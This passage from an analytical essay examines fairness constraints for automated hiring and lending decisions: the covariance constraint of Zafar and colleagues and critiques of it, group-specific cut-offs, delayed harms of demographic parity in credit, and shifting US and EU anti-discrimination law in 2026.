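Lipton and colleagues tested Zafar and colleagues' code on 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women, and women had longer hair. (The printed formulas give long hair and long experience to the same group, presumably by mistake.) The constrained rule selected women at 105 per cent of the men's rate. It also rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, although a person with 12 years had a 99 per cent chance of being hired under the old practice. Several men with too little experience were selected because their hair was long.

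Hair length is a deliberately contrived feature, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate. To simulate bias, the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected and trained on the altered data. The remaining features, such as country and research interests, were only weakly related to sex. Given one male and one female applicant, a model using these features would correctly identify the woman 59 per cent of the time.

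The constraint switched 43 test applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose features were more typical of male applicants. Many of the applicants who gained were men with features more typical of women. The constraint raised the women's admission rate from 71.4 per cent of the men's to 77.6 per cent, the highest ratio at any setting. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised this ratio to 78.3 per cent at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100 per cent when accuracy fell by less than one more point.

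Separate cut-offs also leave the order within each group unchanged, so the bank never refuses a woman while approving another whom it considers less likely to repay. The bank can choose the cut-offs so that no woman loses a loan she would have received without the correction. Lipton and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities are known, no rule that ignores the attribute can be more accurate than the best such cut-offs at the same decision rates.

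Their comparison on five public datasets is weaker evidence. The table gives the disadvantaged group's decision rate as a percentage of the other group's.

| Dataset and attribute | No constraint | Covariance constraint | Group cut-offs, same accuracy as the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Bank marketing, marital status | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit card default, sex | 88 | 85 | 100 |
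| Employee attrition, marital status | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer attrition, marital status | 49 | 84 | 100 |

The census figures come from the Adult data, on which Zafar et al. and Yao et al. both found that the constraint removed much of the gap. On the credit card data, the constrained rule was right 74 per cent of the time, but predicting that nobody defaults would have been right more than 77 per cent of the time. Something probably went wrong in training, so the constraint may work better than the table suggests. The theorem and the admissions experiment do not depend on these results.

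### Open and hidden unequal treatment

The usual reply is that group-specific cut-offs are overt disparate treatment, which the covariance constraint was designed to avoid. This objection matters more now than in 2017, because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has rescinded its decades-old guidelines on when employers could voluntarily take race or sex into account to correct an imbalance. As Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains, employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

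Leaving the attribute out of the finished rule may not be enough to avoid disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues note that disparate treatment legally includes intentional discrimination through proxies, such as literacy tests for voters. But they think that using the attribute only in training fits the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city in that case threw out a promotion test after seeing the results by race, whereas the constraint shapes the rule before it is applied to anyone.

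Wilms and Heitz found that a rule trained without sex as an input had learned to imitate separate cut-offs for men and women. They ask whether such a rule is discriminatory if explicit cut-offs are. If the answer depends only on whether the protected attribute is an input, an organisation can lawfully get nearly the same decisions by using enough correlated features. If it depends on the purpose of the training, the covariance constraint is open to the same objection, since its purpose is to change the groups' results.

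### Parity by taking decisions away

On the Adult data, the constrained rules of Zafar and colleagues moved men out of the favourable class and women into it. On the Bank Marketing data, they reached parity only by taking favourable predictions away from the better-off group (clients under 25 or over 60), so the other clients gained nothing.

Group sizes help to explain this. The favoured group has 1,978 people and the other has 39,210. Suppose ordinary training selects 25 per cent of the favoured group and 5 per cent of the other. Lowering the higher rate to 5 per cent changes about 400 decisions, while raising the lower rate to 25 per cent changes about 7,800. Most people in the larger group did not subscribe, so most of those 7,800 changes would be mistakes. Training that minimises the loss will therefore tend to lower the higher rate when the favoured group is small and few people have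 favourable labels.

Few people would mind not being predicted to subscribe to a term deposit, but when the decisions are about loans or jobs, this kind of parity harms some people and helps nobody. Neither the parity gap nor the four-fifths rule reveals this, so one has to compare each group's decision rate with and without the constraint.

The person-by-person version of the reversed program avoids the problem. When Zafar and colleagues used it to protect everyone in the better-off group whom the ordinary rule had selected, the rule reached parity by selecting more people from both groups, but lost some accuracy. Because the score is linear, the protection also covers new applicants whose features are a weighted average of protected people's features, but it isn't guaranteed for other new applicants.

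This solution also requires more favourable decisions in total. A bank may be able to lend more, but an employer with ten vacancies cannot hire fifteen people. When the number of places is fixed, equalising the rates takes places from some people and gives them to others.

### Are equal rates the right goal?

The case for demographic parity is strongest when the labels are wrong. In the admissions experiment, the true admission rates were almost equal, and the relabelling cut the women's recorded rate by a quarter. Requiring equal rates roughly restores the overall numbers, but it does not necessarily admit the women wronged by the relabelling, because the corrupted records no longer show who they were.

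Now suppose that the labels are right, and 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women would repay. Even a bank that knew exactly who would repay would have to make at least 20 mistakes to lend at equal rates. It could refuse 20 men who would repay, lend to 20 women who would default, or do some of each. In such cases, Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing error rates instead.

Both situations can produce the same records. If 80 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women have favourable labels, the data alone do not show whether the women were less likely to repay or whether someone judged them unfairly. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the labels arose. A record of a missed payment is less likely to be wrong than a manager's opinion of an employee, although the terms of the loan may have made payment harder for some borrowers than for others.

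Lipton and colleagues have a further objection, which applies even when the labels are biased. An ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability of a favourable label, and people can decide openly how to correct that estimate for bias. In the bank's case, a score of 0.1 means an estimated 52 per cent chance of repayment. A constrained score mixes that estimate with a correction for group averages, so its meaning is no longer clear. A bank that also uses scores to set interest rates would need a separate, unconstrained model.

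### When a favourable decision does harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers after they get a loan. In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. Someone who repays with probability $\rho$ can therefore expect a change of

$$75\rho-150(1-\rho)=225\rho-150,$$

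which is positive only if $\rho$ is above two thirds. The bank has more to lose. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers with $\rho$ above 0.8. A bank that simply maximises profit therefore never lowers a group's average credit score in this model, but it does refuse some people whom a loan would help.

An invented example shows how parity can help or harm. In the disadvantaged group, 20 per cent of people repay with probability 0.9, 30 per cent with probability 0.7 and 50 per cent with probability 0.4. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

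| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's credit scores |
|---|---|
| 20%, the most profitable rate without parity | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 80% | −5.25 |

Suppose that in the other group, 80 per cent of people repay with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.4. Under parity, the bank picks the common lending rate that earns it the most. If the groups are equally large, that rate is 50 per cent, and the disadvantaged group does better than without parity. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 18 per cent of the population, the rate is 80 per cent. The bank then accepts losses on a few risky borrowers to keep its many safe ones, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls.

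Liu and colleagues found the same kind of harm using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in a population where 18 per cent of borrowers were Black. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Neither maximising profit nor approving the same share of would-be repayers in each group had this effect. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that demographic parity no longer lowered their average score.

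The result depends on the assumed gains and losses, and the model leaves out any harm from being refused, such as having to turn to a more expensive lender. Liu and colleagues also show that parity is more likely to help if the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group, because the bank would otherwise make that group too few loans. If a good model of outcomes exists, they suggest using it directly to maximise the disadvantaged group's gain, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit.

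A bank that uses a separate cut-off for each group lends to the safest borrowers in each. A covariance constraint can lead to riskier loans at the same lending rates, because the additional loans may go to people with features that correlate with group membership instead of the next-safest borrowers.

### What the organisation has to have

Training with the constraint and measuring the gap afterwards both require the sensitive attribute of everyone in the records. Lenders and employers do not always have it, and in the United States the pressure to collect it is easing. Since 1966, larger employers have had to report how many men, women and members of each racial group they employ in ten job categories. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reported in July that the EEOC had voted 2–1 for a proposal to end this requirement. Those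 totals cover employees, not applicants, so they could not be used to train a rule, but they let outsiders see who gets hired.

The guarantee also depends on the population staying much as it was. In the bank's original rule with zero covariance, the weights were −0.2 on income and 0.4 on years in the job, and men averaged 2 units more income and 1 more year. Suppose women's incomes rise until the income difference is only 1 unit. The difference in average scores, men's minus women's, becomes $-0.2\times1+0.4\times1=0.2$. Women's higher incomes have made the rule favour men, because the negative weight on income now offsets less of men's advantage in years. The bank has to retrain the rule as applicants change, and it needs fresh data on their sex to detect when retraining is needed.

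Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, argue that fairness belongs to the whole decision system and not to the prediction model. The people who build a model and those who use it often work in different departments or companies. A fairness constraint in training can only work if the users apply a fixed rule to the model's output. A loan officer who also considers the interest rate, or overrides the score for some applicants, can reopen a gap in decision rates that training had closed.

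### The law in late 2026

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Agencies generally took a ratio below 80 per cent between two groups' selection rates as evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller difference could also count if it was statistically and practically significant. Suppose an employer hires 50 per cent of 10,000 men and 42 per cent of 10,000 women. The ratio is 84 per cent, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference is about 11 times its standard error and cannot plausibly be due to chance.

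Federal agencies are now abandoning this framework. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded in a 9 June opinion that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. It named the Uniform Guidelines as an example. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines pushed employers towards racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal results regardless of intent.

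The EEOC's enforcement plan now prioritises disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*. The Federal Trade Commission has abandoned disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC has also proposed to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review noted that the official timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

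None of this repeals the statute, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. Former EEOC leaders also dispute the Justice Department's reasoning, arguing that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible (summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*). Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) advise employers to keep checking their procedures for adverse impact.

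Another problem is whether European law allows an organisation to use the sensitive data at all. Data protection law specially protects data about race, health and religion, but not about sex or age. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems.

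A regulator investigating disparate impact would want each group's decision rate among real applicants, at the cut-off in use, and evidence that the rule serves a legitimate need. A small covariance shows only that the groups had similar average scores in the training records. The decision rates and accuracy of rules trained at several covariance thresholds would be more useful, because they document a search for a less discriminatory alternative. As a benchmark for this search, Wilms and Heitz offer the best possible trade-off between performance and parity, which can be estimated from the distribution of success probabilities in each group without access to the organisation's model. But their benchmark allows a different cut-off for each group, so a lawful rule may be unable to reach it.

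The same documents could hurt an employer accused of disparate treatment. They would show that the employer used data on race or sex to change who gets hired, even though the finished rule does not use either.
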